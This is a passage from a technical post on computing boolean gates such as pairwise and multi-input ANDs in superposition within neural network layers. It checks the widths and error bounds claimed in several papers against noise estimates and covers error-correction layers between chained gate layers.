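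The original observation may also be less general than it seemed. Another commenter used a different model on Amazon reviews, and tried to read the XOR of a review's sentiment and which name, "Alice" or "Bob", had been added to it. Probes for the separate features exceeded 90% accuracy. The XOR probe's accuracy varied by layer and reached at most 75%, which is no better than the baseline if the four combinations were about equally common. The commenter called this result preliminary and low-confidence.

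Later work confirms the mechanism in simpler settings. Newgas froze the first layer of a small network at random values and trained only the readouts for all pairwise ANDs. The readout weights were positive where a neuron's two input weights were alike and negative where they differed, a pattern similar to the one found when the first layer was also trained. Training therefore found essentially the sign-agreement readout. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) proves that a random nonlinear layer makes data from two linear subspaces linearly separable with high probability, and XOR data are a special case of its model. Neither result shows that random mixing produces the XORs in a language model. A more direct test would keep the trained features, replace a single later layer with random weights, and check whether the XORs remain readable.

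## When the input features already share dimensions

The random-group layer receives each input feature on its own coordinate, but a layer inside a larger network usually receives features already in superposition, as a vector a = Φb. Newgas trains directly on the raw features instead. Hänni and colleagues state in their Theorem 2 that for some encoding Φ, a layer with d = Õ(√m/ε²) neurons still makes the AND of every pair readable when its input also has only d dimensions.

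### Decoding and grouping in one weight matrix

Their construction decodes the input and then applies the random-group layer. It uses nearly perpendicular feature directions of length 1, so the matrix Φᵀ, which has these directions as its rows, estimates all m features at once. Let C be the random-group layer's connection matrix, with a 1 where a neuron connects to a feature and a 0 elsewhere. The new layer computes

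ReLU(CΦᵀa − 1).

With perfect decoding, this would equal the original layer's output, ReLU(Cb − 1).

Both steps are linear, so the network doesn't need to compute the m estimates separately. C is a d × m matrix and Φᵀ is m × d, so their product CΦᵀ is a single d × d weight matrix. Each of its rows is the sum of the directions of the features in one neuron's group.

### The noise at each neuron

In practice, interference gives the estimate of each feature k an error e_k, typically of size √(s/d). If N of the features in a neuron's group are active, the neuron's input is

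N − 1 + (the sum of e_k over all the features in the group).

The group contains about pm features, and nearly all of them are absent. When each feature has its own coordinate, an absent feature adds exactly zero to the neuron's input. Here it adds its decoding error. For random directions these errors are nearly independent and have random signs, so their sum has a typical size of

√(pm) · √(s/d) = √(pms/d).

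Small errors can add up to a large one. With a million features, 100,000 neurons, three active features and p = 0.02, each pair of features shares 40 neurons on average, and each estimate is off by only about 0.005. But a neuron adds up 20,000 estimates, and their errors total about 0.77, while a true AND raises the neuron's input to only 1.

Averaging over neurons does not remove this noise. Suppose one feature of a pair is active and no other active feature connects to the neuron. The neuron's input should be 0, but it equals the noise. The ReLU sets negative values to 0 and keeps positive ones, so its mean output is about 0.40 times the noise's standard deviation. In the example, this raises the reading of the false AND by about 0.31 on average, however many neurons the readout uses.

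A smaller p would reduce the noise, but every pair must share some neurons, so p can't fall much below 1/√d. At p = 1/√d, the square of the noise is ms/d^1.5. The scheme therefore works only while m is well below d^1.5/s, so the width has to grow as m^(2/3).

The constants are large. With 40 shared neurons per pair, reducing the average false reading from 0.31 to 0.1 for a million features takes about 450,000 neurons, so the features outnumber the dimensions by only about two to one. A billion features would need about 45 million neurons, which raises the ratio to about 22 to one.

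A different bias makes the layer less sensitive to the noise without changing the exponent. If the bias is −3/2 and the readout doubles every output, a neuron connected to both members of an active pair still contributes 2 · (2 − 3/2) = 1. If only one member is active, the neuron's input is −1/2, so it outputs zero unless the noise exceeds 1/2. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, the average false contribution falls from 0.1 to about 0.004. However, each stray active feature adds 2 instead of 1 to the reading of a true AND. Adler and Shavit also use the ReLU to remove noise from imperfect decoding matrices.

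### Three stated widths

Hänni and colleagues give three different widths for pairwise ANDs of superposed inputs:

| Width | Where they state it | Assumptions | Check against the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Õ(m^(2/3)) | Abstract | Fixed s; no encoding specified | Agrees with the noise estimate for decoding and grouping |
| Õ(√m) | Theorem 2 | Fixed s and ε; free choice of encoding | True, but the proof does not establish it |
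| d, for any m polynomial in d | Corollary 4 | Exactly s active features, with s fixed; error Õ(1/√d) | Follows from Theorem 14 |

No theorem in the paper gives the **m^(2/3)** width for all pairs. The closest is Theorem 11, which computes a chosen list of about m ANDs. It assigns each AND on the list a random set of about √(d/s) neurons, so each neuron serves about m/√(sd) ANDs and collects about that many decoding errors. The theorem requires

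ε_in² · m · d · √(d/s)

to be small, where ε_in is the decoding error. No input in superposition can meet this condition, because overlapping directions make ε_in at least about 1/√d. The count of errors per neuron shows that the factor d should divide the expression instead. With that correction and a decoding error of √(s/d), the list can have up to about d^1.5/√s entries, which again gives a width of order m^(2/3) for fixed s.

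The proof sketch of Theorem 2 says only that careful tracking of the errors leads to the √m width. The noise estimate contradicts that claim. At d = √m and p = 1/√d, the noise is √s · m^(1/8), which grows with m. For a million features with three active, the noise is nearly 10, while the signal is 1.

The appendix derives the same Õ(√m) width by applying Theorem 11 to the list of all pairs. That list has about m²/2 entries, so the corrected condition requires a width of order m^(4/3), which is more than the number of features. The proof treats features with many partners separately and gives some of them their own blocks of neurons. When the list contains all pairs, those blocks require even more neurons, on the order of m²/s². The survey by Shi and colleagues repeats the paper's Õ(√m) width.

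Corollary 4 allows far more features than either of the other results. A layer with d neurons can handle d² or d¹⁰ features, and the number of features, m, affects the error only through logarithms. The corollary follows from Theorem 14 on the Gaussian layer. The theorem's condition on input length holds when exactly s features are active.

The Gaussian layer avoids the d^1.5 limit because it does not require particular weights. A neuron's effective weight for feature k is the dot product of its row of d weights with the direction φ_k. In the random-group construction, the effective weights are meant to be exactly 0 or 1. With more features than dimensions, a row can't set them all independently, so each is off by about √(pm/d), but the readout still uses the intended pattern. In a Gaussian layer, the readout uses the signs of the effective weights that the random row actually produces.

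With more than d^1.5 features, the random-group layer may need a different readout rather than more neurons. Once the misses are much larger than 1, the layer's effective weights are themselves nearly Gaussian, so the sign-agreement readout should recover the ANDs.

### Using the random groups as the encoding

Theorem 2 only requires that some suitable encoding exists, so the connection matrix C can itself be the encoding. The incoming vector is then a = Cb, and each of its coordinates already counts the active features in one neuron's group. The layer needs no mixing weights. It subtracts 1 from each coordinate and applies the ReLU:

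ReLU(a − 1) = ReLU(Cb − 1).

This is exactly the output of the original random-group layer. Without decoding there is no decoding noise, so Theorem 1 applies unchanged and the width is Õ(1/ε²). For fixed ε and large m, this width is far below √m, so Theorem 2 is true even though its proof does not establish it.

The inputs are still in superposition. The direction of feature k has ones on the neurons in its code Γ(k) and zeros elsewhere, and the cosine between two such directions is about p. Averaging the coordinates in Γ(k) reads feature k with a mean error of at most sp.

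The earlier estimate for a million features, with at most three active and every false reading below 0.2, was about 515,000 neurons at a p near 0.04. If the groups serve as the encoding, the same layer can take a vector of 515,000 numbers as input instead of a million, without adding neurons or error. With random directions and a decoding step, each neuron would have noise of about 0.5. When one feature of the pair is active, that noise alone would raise the average false reading by about 0.2, which is the entire limit.

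The overhead from superposed inputs in this construction therefore comes from a mismatch between the encoding the layer receives and the one that suits it. A layer deep inside a network receives whatever the previous layer produces, and several later layers may have to use the same vector, so results for encodings not tailored to the layer are more relevant there.

### Reading pairs from a random encoding

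In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (the same study as *The Ball and the Box*), Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many dimensions a random encoding needs before every pairwise AND can be read from it. The entries of Φ are independent normal variables with variance 1/d, and the s active features are chosen at random, independently of Φ. Each pair has its own threshold unit, which outputs 1 if the sum of the two readings, φ_k · a + φ_l · a, exceeds a bias θ, and 0 otherwise.

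They count only the dimensions d of the stored vector. For a million features there would also be about 5 × 10¹¹ threshold units, so this does not compute U-AND with few neurons. It separates the requirements for reading the inputs from those for sharing neurons between ANDs.

Li and colleagues use two criteria for success. The expected-count criterion requires the expected number of wrong outputs to tend to zero as s and m/s grow. The reliability criterion requires the probability that all outputs are right to tend to one. The first implies the second, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the expected number of errors. The second can hold without the first if errors are rare but come in very large batches.

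Each criterion has two choices of bias, midpoint and optimised. Without noise, a pair's sum is the number of its features that are active, so the midpoint bias is θ = 3/2, halfway between 1 and 2. The optimised bias depends on s, m and d. It is usually closer to 2, because pairs with one active feature greatly outnumber pairs with two and so have more chances to produce an extreme error.

Each combination of criterion and bias has a sharp threshold for d. If d exceeds the threshold by any fixed percentage, the criterion holds in the limit. If d is below it by any fixed percentage, the expected number of errors tends to infinity, or the probability of a fully correct output tends to zero.

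### Where the four formulas come from

The noise in a single reading has a standard deviation of about σ = √(s/d). Among the s active features, the largest deviation is about λ₁σ, where λ₁ = √(2 ln s). Among the m − s absent features, it is about λ₀σ, where λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − s)).

*Reliability.* The highest sum for a pair with one active feature is 1 + (λ₁ + λ₀)σ, which combines the highest active reading with the highest absent one. The lowest sum for a pair with two active features is about 2 − 2λ₁σ, which combines the two lowest active readings. With the midpoint bias, the first sum must stay below 3/2, so d must exceed 4s(λ₁ + λ₀)². With an optimised bias, θ can lie anywhere between the two sums, so the first only has to stay below the second. This requires (3λ₁ + λ₀)σ < 1, so d must exceed s(3λ₁ + λ₀)².

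*Expected count.* The expected number of errors is the sum of the pairs' individual error probabilities, so it does not depend on whether errors occur together. The noise in a pair's sum has a standard deviation of √2·σ, and there are s(m − s) pairs with one active feature. Their expected number of errors becomes small once the gap between 1 and θ exceeds

√2·σ · √(2 ln(s(m − s))) = √2·σ · √(λ₁² + λ₀²).

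By the same calculation, the gap between θ and 2 must be about 2λ₁σ for the roughly s²/2 pairs with two active features. The midpoint bias must satisfy the first condition with a gap of 1/2, while an optimised bias divides the total gap of 1 between the two conditions.

The table lists the four results and their values for 10 active features out of a million. The limiting forms apply when ln s is negligible compared with ln m.

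| Criterion | Bias | Dimensions needed | Limiting form | Full formula, s = 10, m = 1,000,000 | Limiting form, same s and m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | Midpoint | 8s(λ₁² + λ₀²) | 16·s·ln m | 2,579 | 2,210 |
| Reliability | Midpoint | 4s(λ₁ + λ₀)² | 8·s·ln m | 2,192 | 1,105 |
| Expected count | Optimised | 2s(√2·λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² | 4·s·ln m | 1,518 | 553 |
| Reliability | Optimised | s(3λ₁ + λ₀)² | 2·s·ln m | 1,368 | 276 |

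In the limiting forms, the choice of criterion and bias changes the width by a factor of eight, but at this size the full formulas differ by less than a factor of two. The limiting form also greatly underestimates the smallest threshold. There λ₁ is 2.15 and λ₀ is 5.26, so 3λ₁ + λ₀ is 11.7, but the limiting form keeps only λ₀. After squaring, the full formula is about five times the limiting form. The two converge so slowly that even with 10¹⁰⁰ features the ratio would be 1.7. In the opposite extreme, where ln s is close to ln m, all four thresholds approach 32·s·ln s.

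Even the full formulas are only first-order results for large s. A rough calculation from the exact distribution of the readings suggests that with 1,368 dimensions and an optimised bias of about 1.63, all outputs would be right on roughly 85% of inputs.

### Why shared readings separate the two criteria

The two criteria differ because pairs share readings. The sums for the s(m − s) pairs with one active feature are all made from only s active readings and m − s absent ones, so the largest deviation among them is at most the sum of the two separate maxima, (λ₁ + λ₀)σ, or 7.4σ for the example in the table. If the sums were independent, the largest deviation would be about √2·√(λ₁² + λ₀²)·σ, or 8.0σ. The required width grows with the square of the largest deviation, and the ratio of the two squares approaches two as λ₀ becomes much larger than λ₁.

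Li and colleagues describe this geometrically by plotting each pair as a point whose coordinates are the deviations of its active and absent readings. Independent pairs would fill a disc, which is the ball in the other title. Shared readings instead form a grid inside a rectangle, the box, which fits within the disc.

Sharing also explains why the expected number of errors can be enormous even when errors almost never occur. One active feature takes part in m − 1 pairs, so an unusually high reading of that feature pushes many of those pairs over the bias together. Such inputs are very rare, but each produces so many errors that they dominate the average.

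### Simulations of very large encodings

Simulating a trillion feature directions is impractical, so Li and colleagues draw the readings from their exact distribution instead. To check every pair, they draw the readings of the s active features and only the few largest and smallest readings of the absent features. They run 4,096 random trials at each setting.

One set of simulations has 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴, or about 1.1 trillion. The first-order formula gives about 355,000 as the number of dimensions needed for reliability with an optimised bias. All outputs were right in 15% of trials at 273,000 dimensions, 83% at 328,000 and 97% at 369,000, so the formula's value is near the upper end of the transition from failure to success. At 369,000 dimensions, all outputs were right in 3,984 of the 4,096 trials with the bias optimised for reliability, but in only 2 with the midpoint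 bias.

Another simulation tested how far the two criteria can differ. It used 1,024⁶⁴ features, the midpoint bias and a width 1.5 times that at the centre of the reliability transition. All 4,096 trials were entirely correct. Numerical integration still gave an expected number of wrong outputs of about 2.8 × 10¹⁹, an average that no realistic number of trials would have revealed.

A layer can have very high average accuracy and still get at least one AND wrong on most inputs. In the trillion-feature case with 273,000 dimensions, 85% of trials had at least one wrong output, but the expected fraction of wrong outputs was about 7 × 10⁻²². The fraction is so small because nearly all pairs have no active feature, and those pairs are easy to get right. Li and colleagues prove that for any fixed valid bias, the expected fraction of wrong outputs tends to zero whenever d/s tends to infinity, however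 many features there are.

### What else changes the required width

The thresholds apply when the set of active features is random. If an adversary chooses the set, the midpoint rule needs a width of order s²·ln m, provided ln s is much smaller than ln m.

They also assume that the stored vector contains nothing else. If it also carries active features from other, independent random encodings that these units never read, the factor s at the front of each formula becomes the total number of active features, while λ₁ and λ₀ stay the same. With 30 such features alongside the original 10, the smallest threshold rises from 1,368 dimensions to about 5,470.

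Computing an AND takes fewer dimensions if a separate threshold unit first recovers each feature's exact value and exact logic then combines the recovered values. Recovery requires only s(λ₁ + λ₀)² dimensions, or 548 in the example with a million features. Adding two noisy readings directly requires 2.5 times as many because the bias must also allow for the sum of the two lowest active readings. Recovery reduces the dimensions of the stored vector but adds a layer of a million neurons.

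An encoding that is not linear in the features can avoid the factor of ln m altogether. Li and colleagues number the features from 1 to m and store the coefficients of the polynomial

P(y) = the product of (y − j)² over the active features j.

Storing the coefficients of P takes 2s numbers, or 20 for ten active features, since the leading coefficient is always 1 and need not be stored. P(k) is 0 if feature k is active and at least 1 if it is absent. A threshold unit can therefore test whether features k and l are both active by checking whether P(k) + P(l) is less than 1/2. For fixed k and l, this sum is a linear function of the stored coefficients plus a constant, so the unit is an ordinary threshold gate.

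The code is extremely sensitive to noise, because with a million features the constant coefficient can approach 10¹²⁰, while the unit has to distinguish 0 from 1. But the code shows that the ln m factor comes from reading a random linear encoding with threshold units, not from the pairwise ANDs.

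## From pairwise ANDs to other logic gates

For boolean values x and y, the AND is the product xy. Every two-input gate is a linear combination of 1, x, y and xy, because such combinations can produce any outputs on the four possible inputs. For example, x + y equals 2 when both inputs are 1, so subtracting xy gives OR and subtracting 2xy gives XOR.

| Gate | Formula | Largest error if every reading is within ε | Largest error if x and y are exact |
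|---|---|---|---|
| x OR y | x + y − xy | 3ε | ε |
| x XOR y | x + y − 2xy | 4ε | 2ε |
| x but not y | x − xy | 2ε | ε |

If readouts exist for x, y and xy, adding them with these weights gives a readout for the gate without extra neurons. Eight of the 16 possible gates, including NAND, also need the constant because they output 1 when both inputs are 0. On sparse inputs, these gates usually output 1.

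Newgas reaches the same result by sorting neurons into classes. In the layer that Newgas trained, each input weight takes one of two values, one positive and one negative. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes: A (both weights positive), B₁ and B₂ (one of each) and C (both negative). With typical weights of 0.1 and −0.25, a bias of 0.05 and no other active features, the class outputs combine into

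x AND y = 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) and x XOR y = (20/3)(B₁ + B₂ − 2C).

The four classes respond differently enough that combinations of them can produce any two-input truth table. Three inputs produce eight classes, enough for any three-input truth table, but Newgas notes that the error grows quickly with the number of inputs.

### Carrying the original features along

The random-group layer doesn't preserve single features. If only feature k is active, no neuron has two active features in its group, so every neuron outputs 0, as it would for an empty input. No readout of the layer can therefore compute "k OR l". Hänni and colleagues describe pairwise-AND layers as representing any one-layer boolean circuit, but this construction does so only if something else carries the original features.

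A skip connection can carry the individual features past the layer. Alternatively, the layer can include a second set of d neurons with the same random groups and a bias of 0, which doubles its width. Each of these neurons outputs N, the number of active features in its group, so we can read a feature by averaging over its code, as we did when the groups served as the encoding. The Gaussian layer doesn't need these extra neurons because single features can already be read from its activations.

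### How the errors add

The error limits in the table come from multiplying each reading's error by the size of its weight and adding the results. A readout can reliably distinguish 0 from 1 only if its error is below 1/2, so XOR needs ε below 1/8, or below 1/4 if x and y are exact. The best linear estimate of an AND from the raw inputs, (x + y)/2 − 1/4, has an error of exactly 1/4, so it just misses the second limit. Substituting it for xy in the XOR formula gives 1/2 for every input.

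Actual errors can be smaller, because errors in the readings of x, y and xy can partly cancel when they come from the same stray features. With both sets of random-group neurons, the difference N − ReLU(N − 1) is 0 if N is 0 and 1 otherwise. The average of this difference over the neurons connected to both k and l gives a reading of "k OR l", which is exactly 1 whenever the OR is true. When the OR is false and s other features are active, the mean reading is 1 − (1 − p)ˢ, or 0.14 for p = 0.05 and s = 3.

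A similar subtraction extends the earlier single-neuron AND to OR and XOR, again for two features that are readable to within ε. If z is the sum of their readings, the AND neuron outputs ReLU(z − 1). Subtracting its output once from that of a second neuron, ReLU(z), gives OR, and subtracting it twice gives XOR. Neither result changes faster than z, so both are within 2ε of their true values, like the AND. The composition proof in Hänni and colleagues uses weaker readouts, x + y − 3/4 for AND and x + y − 1/4 for OR. These separate true from false, but they can differ from the correct 0 or 1 by 3/4 even when x and y are exact.

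### ANDs of more than two inputs

Lemma 5 of Hänni and colleagues extends the random-group layer to the AND of every set of n features. The bias changes from −1 to −n + 1, so a neuron outputs

ReLU(N − n + 1),

which is positive only if at least n features in its group are active. The readout averages the neurons connected to all n chosen features. There are about dpⁿ of these, so p has to rise with n to keep the set from being empty. The lemma uses p = log²m/d^(1/n), which gives log^(2n) m neurons per readout.

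As with pairs, the mean error is largest when all but one of the n features are active. It is then (s − n + 1)p, or roughly sp when n is much smaller than s. To keep it below ε with the lemma's p, the width must satisfy

d > ((s − n + 1) · log²m/ε)ⁿ.

For n inputs, p has to stay below ε/(s − n + 1) while dpⁿ has to be at least of order log m, so the required width d grows as 1/εⁿ. For pairs this is 1/ε², which agrees with Theorem 1, but the lemma states a width of Õ(n/ε²) for every n. At that width, the second condition requires p to be at least about ε^(2/n), ignoring factors of n and log m. For n = 4 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.1, which is ten times ε and violates the first condition, so no choice of p satisfies both.

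For example, with p = 0.05 and 40 neurons per readout, pairwise ANDs take 16,000 neurons. ANDs of three inputs take 320,000 and ANDs of four take 6.4 million, since each extra input multiplies the width by 1/p = 20. The mean error is 0.1 for all three if s is 3, 4 and 5 respectively. These layers are still much narrower than naive ones with one neuron per AND, which for 1,000 features would need about 166 million neurons for triples and 41 billion for sets of four.

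In the proof sketch, the interference is claimed only to tend to zero as m grows. This supports the weaker result that, for fixed s, n and ε, a width of some power of log m is enough. The lemma's Õ(n/ε²) is consistent with this, because Õ hides any power of log m, and for large enough m an extra power of log m exceeds any fixed power of 1/ε. The sketch doesn't show how the width grows if ε shrinks as a power of 1/m.

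A direct calculation, which extends the earlier idea of squaring the activations, shows that a dense layer can achieve 1/ε² growth for fixed s and n. Each feature gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and z is the sum of the active features' signs. Multiplying zⁿ by the signs of n chosen features, dividing by n!, and averaging over D independent choices of signs estimates the AND of those features. If all n are active, n! terms in the expansion of zⁿ contain each of them once. The signs in these terms cancel, so together they contribute 1 to the average. Every other term keeps at least one random sign and averages to zero. If any of the n features is inactive, all the terms average to zero.

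Since z is a whole number between −s and s, 2s ReLU neurons and a constant term can compute zⁿ exactly. The largest sampling error over all ANDs and inputs shrinks in proportion to √(ln m/D). Keeping this error below ε therefore requires a total width, 2sD, proportional to ln m/ε², although the constant of proportionality grows quickly with n.

Much of the cost of extra inputs comes from sharing neurons between gates. Li and colleagues instead give each gate its own threshold unit and count only the dimensions of the stored vector. With λ₁ = √(2 ln s) and λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − s)) as before, their general formula for reliability with an optimised bias gives these requirements:

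| Gate | Dimensions needed | For s = 10 and m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AND of 2 | s(3λ₁ + λ₀)² | 1,368 |
| AND of 3 | s(5λ₁ + λ₀)² | 2,556 |
| AND of 4 | s(7λ₁ + λ₀)² | 4,112 |
| OR of 2 | s(λ₁ + 3λ₀)² | 3,210 |
| Majority of 3 | 9s(λ₁ + λ₀)² | 4,932 |

OR needs more dimensions than AND because both of its inputs are absent when it is false. The bias therefore has to exceed the sum of the two highest readings among nearly a million absent features. XOR isn't in the table because no single threshold unit can compute it.

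### A shallow circuit in one layer

In a circuit of depth L, each gate reads at most two values from the layer before, so each output depends on at most 2ᴸ inputs. Replacing every gate with its formula and multiplying out turns the output into a weighted sum of ANDs, each of at most 2ᴸ inputs. Repeated inputs simplify because x² = x for boolean values. Hänni and colleagues use this expansion in Theorem 6 to compute a whole circuit in one layer. The layer contains a separate block of neurons for each AND size from 2 to 2ᴸ, and the readout for each output adds the ANDs it needs, with their weights.

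Take the depth-2 circuit (a AND b) OR (c AND d). Its first layer computes ab and cd, and the OR formula then gives

ab + cd − abcd.

The sum adds two pairwise ANDs and subtracts the AND of all four inputs. If all four inputs are active, it equals 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If each AND can be read to within ε, the sum can be read to within 3ε.

Other gates produce many more terms. Swapping the ANDs and ORs gives (a OR b) AND (c OR d), which expands to nine terms:

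ac + ad + bc + bd − abc − abd − acd − bcd + abcd.

If all three gates are replaced with XOR, the circuit computes the parity of the four inputs, which is 1 if an odd number of them are active. This takes 15 terms, one for every non-empty set of inputs. The weights are 1, −2, 4 and −8 for sets of one, two, three and four inputs, so the error can reach 40ε. Parity is the worst case, because no function of the same inputs has a weight of larger magnitude on any of these terms.

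The table shows how the requirements for computing parity grow with depth. The last column uses the earlier figures, p = 0.05 and 40 neurons per readout, for the largest AND.

| Circuit depth | Inputs per output | Terms | Error limit | Neurons for the largest AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4ε | 16,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 40ε | 6.4 million |
| 3 | 8 | 255 | 3,280ε | 1.0 × 10¹² |
| 4 | 16 | 65,535 | 21,523,360ε | 2.6 × 10²² |

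Sparsity removes some of these terms, since at most s inputs can be true at once and an AND of more than s inputs is therefore always false. With s = 3, the depth-4 parity needs only 696 terms, and the error limit falls to 2,496ε. The number of terms still grows exponentially with the depth L, roughly as 2^(sL).

Inputs in superposition require even more neurons. The proof sketch decodes the inputs before grouping them, as in Theorem 2. A larger n requires a larger p, so each neuron sums more decoding errors. Under the noise estimate used for pairs, the required width grows as m^(n/(n+1)), or m^(4/5) for ANDs of four inputs.

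Theorem 6 gives a width of Õ(√m) and an error of Õ(m^(−1/3)) for any circuit with m outputs. A layer of that width can't achieve that error for a circuit that copies its m inputs. Suppose we turn on one input at a time and record all m readings. The m × m table of readings should have ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But every reading is a weighted sum of the layer's d activations plus a constant, so the table has rank at most d + 1. When m is much larger than d, some entry must be wrong by at least about 1/√d. At a width of √m, this is m^(−1/4), which is larger than the theorem's error.

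An error of m^(−1/3) requires a width of about m^(2/3), the width given in the paper's abstract. For fixed s and L, the random-sign layer achieves an error of Õ(m^(−1/4)) at width Õ(√m) if the same random signs also encode the inputs.

### Spreading the gates over several layers

A network with one layer for each level of the circuit needs only pairwise ANDs and the individual features. The parity of 16 inputs then takes 15 XOR gates over four layers, instead of 65,535 terms in one layer. Errors still grow from layer to layer unless the network removes them.

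Adler and Shavit compute ANDs of n inputs this way, using a binary tree. For eight inputs, the first level computes four pairwise ANDs, the second combines them into two, and the third produces the result. Doubling n adds one level to the tree, whereas in the random-group layer it roughly squares the width needed for a given error.

The tree contains n − 1 pairwise ANDs, so implementing it directly takes about n times as many neurons as computing one pairwise AND per output. Adler and Shavit avoid this increase by reusing the copies of the network they already need to handle more than two active inputs. There are on the order of s·2ˢ·log m copies, and each input goes into a random half of them. With high probability, for any set of s active inputs, every pair has a copy that contains both members and none of the other active inputs. The first level of the tree fits into these copies. Each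 later level has half as many gates as the one before, so the total neuron count grows by only a constant factor. Because the number of copies grows as 2ˢ, computing in superposition this way requires s to be at most of order log m′. An AND of n inputs can be true only if n is at most s, so the same limit applies to n.

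## Chaining layers with error correction between them

When a network uses one layer for each level of a circuit, each layer works from the previous layer's imperfect readings. Even a gate with its own neuron can double the error, as with the single-neuron AND, so L layers can multiply it by 2ᴸ. A wider network starts with a smaller error, but the width needed grows exponentially with depth. When features far outnumber the d neurons, linear readouts can't keep every error below about 1/√d. For the error to stay under 1/2 after L doublings, d must exceed 4^(L+1), which is over four trillion neurons for 20 layers.

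Hänni and colleagues instead follow each layer of gates with a layer that only removes error. They construct the gate layer in Theorem 11 and the correction layer in Theorem 21, then alternate the two in Theorem 8. As an example for all three theorems, suppose a million features, with at most s = 4 active at once, are stored in d = 250,000 dimensions. A typical reading is then off by √(s/d) = 0.004.

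### An AND layer for chosen pairs

A circuit level with m two-input gates needs at most m ANDs, out of about m²/2 possible pairs. The construction in Theorem 11 computes only the ANDs that the level needs.

This restriction makes the readings more accurate. In the random-group layer, with the theorem's choice of p, two features share only about log⁴m neurons. If one other active feature connects to one of those neurons, it shifts the reading by 1/log⁴m. That shift is small enough for a fixed ε, but far too large for a correction layer that can correct errors of only about 1/√d. Even the best connection probability for fixed s, p ≈ d^(−1/3), leaves a worst error of order d^(−1/3).

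The targeted layer gives each wanted pair its own random set of about √(d/s) neurons, or 250 in the example. The sets overlap, so each neuron still serves many pairs. A feature has a random sign, +1 or −1, on each neuron in its sets. The neuron adds up the signed readings of its features, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU.

The readout for a pair averages the neurons in the pair's set where both features have sign +1, about a quarter of the set. If both features are active, such a neuron computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If one is active, it computes 1 − 1 = 0, and if neither is, it gets −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The average is therefore the AND, apart from strays and noise. One stray now shifts the reading by only a small multiple of √(s/d).

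### The input error the AND layer can take

The average neuron serves m/√(sd) pairs, or 1,000 in the example, so it adds up the readings of as many as 2,000 features. If every reading is within ε_in of the truth, the random signs keep the noise at the neuron to about ε_in · √(m/√(sd)), apart from constants and logarithms. Squaring this gives the corrected form of the theorem's input condition:

ε_in² · (m/d) · √(d/s) must be small.

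In the example, this expression is 0.016, while the printed one, with m·d in place of m/d, is about a billion.

The proof also overlooks the bias that a ReLU adds when its input is noise around 0, the same problem that limited the layer with decoding and random groups. With 2,000 features per neuron the noise is about 0.18, so a pair with one active feature reads about 0.07 on average. The theorem states an output error of Õ(s/√d), and s/√d is 0.008 here. A ramp built from two ReLUs repairs this. If z is the neuron's signed sum before the subtraction, then

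3 · (ReLU(z − 4/3) − ReLU(z − 5/3))

is exactly 0 for z up to 4/3 and exactly 1 for z of 5/3 or more. Noise below 1/3 then has no effect, at the price of twice as many ReLUs.

### Features with many partners

The construction so far assumes that each feature belongs to at most some power of log m wanted pairs. A feature in 1,000 pairs would have 1,000 sets of 250 neurons, enough to cover the whole layer of 250,000. Whenever it was active, it would add 1 or −1 to most neurons and spoil the readings of unrelated pairs.

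Hänni and colleagues treat the wanted pairs as a graph, with a point for each feature and a line for each pair, and split it into balanced parts. In a balanced part, every line runs between a group of a features and a group of b features. No feature in the first group has more than m/a partners, and none in the second has more than m/b, so features in the smaller group can have more partners. Each part gets its own neurons. The layer divides these into one block for each feature of the smaller group, and each pair uses a set of about √d/s neurons from the block of its member in that group. A feature with many partners therefore disturbs only its own block.

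The proof gives no argument for its claim that some power of log m such parts is always enough. Sorting the features by their number of partners supplies one, up to a constant factor. The first class holds features with 1 partner, the second those with 2 or 3, the third those with 4 to 7, and so on, so a million features need about 20 classes. Each pair goes into a part according to the classes of its two members. If both members are in the same class, the features are numbered in binary and the pair is sorted by the first digit where its two numbers differ.

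The block construction doesn't cover every part. A block of d/a neurons can hold a set of √d/s neurons only if a is at most s√d. In the example, that allows 2,000 blocks of 125 neurons, so the block construction suits features with about 500 partners or more. The original construction handles features with very few partners. The written proof has no working case for features in between.

The Gaussian layer avoids this gap when s is fixed, because its error of about 1/√d, up to logarithms, doesn't depend on how many partners a feature has. With the two-layer length-balancing network in front of it, each circuit level takes four network layers instead of two. The error stays at about 1/√d from one level to the next, because the proof gives an error term proportional to ε. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* points out that the printed bound would not preserve this scale, because it has a term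 √(sε) instead, which is of order d^(−1/4) when ε is 1/√d.

### The error-correction layer

The correction layer of Theorem 21 takes a vector from which all m features can be read to within ε_in and returns a fresh encoding of the same features. Its weights come from a new random code for each feature. Each feature connects to each neuron with probability p = 1/√(sd), so its code has about √(d/s) neurons, and each connection has a random sign. The layer works in three steps.

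1. It reads all m features from the incoming vector.
2. It writes each reading onto the neurons of that feature's code, multiplied by the signs.
3. It rounds the total at each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

Reading and writing merge into one d × d matrix, as decoding and grouping did. The rounding uses a staircase made of ReLUs. A single step is

step(z) = 3 · (ReLU(z − 1/3) − ReLU(z − 2/3)),

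which is 0 below 1/3, rises in a straight line, and is 1 above 2/3. The full staircase is

step(z) + step(z − 1) − step(−z) − step(−z − 1).

It is flat within 1/3 of each whole number from −2 to 2. Each of the d coordinates uses eight ReLUs, a constant factor that the theorem's "width d" leaves out.

The total at each neuron is a whole number plus interference. The whole number is the sum of the signs of the active features connected to the neuron. The interference is the signed sum of the reading errors of all the connected features, active or absent. If the interference is below 1/3 at every neuron, the staircase removes it, and the output is exactly the rounded sum of the active features' codes. The incoming errors therefore can't build up over many layers.

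### One neuron in numbers

In the example, p is 0.001. A neuron connects to about 1,000 of the million features, and a feature's code has about 250 neurons. If one of the four active features connects to this neuron, with sign −1, the whole-number part of the neuron's input is −1. The 1,000 reading errors of about 0.004 add up to about 0.13, so the neuron might receive −1.11, and the staircase returns −1.

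The random signs matter most when the errors are systematic, such as the false readings of the random-group layer, which are never negative. A thousand errors of +0.004 would add up to 4 and swamp the signal. When about half of the connections are negative, the same errors typically sum to 0.13. This works because the layer's signs are independent of the errors that reach it.

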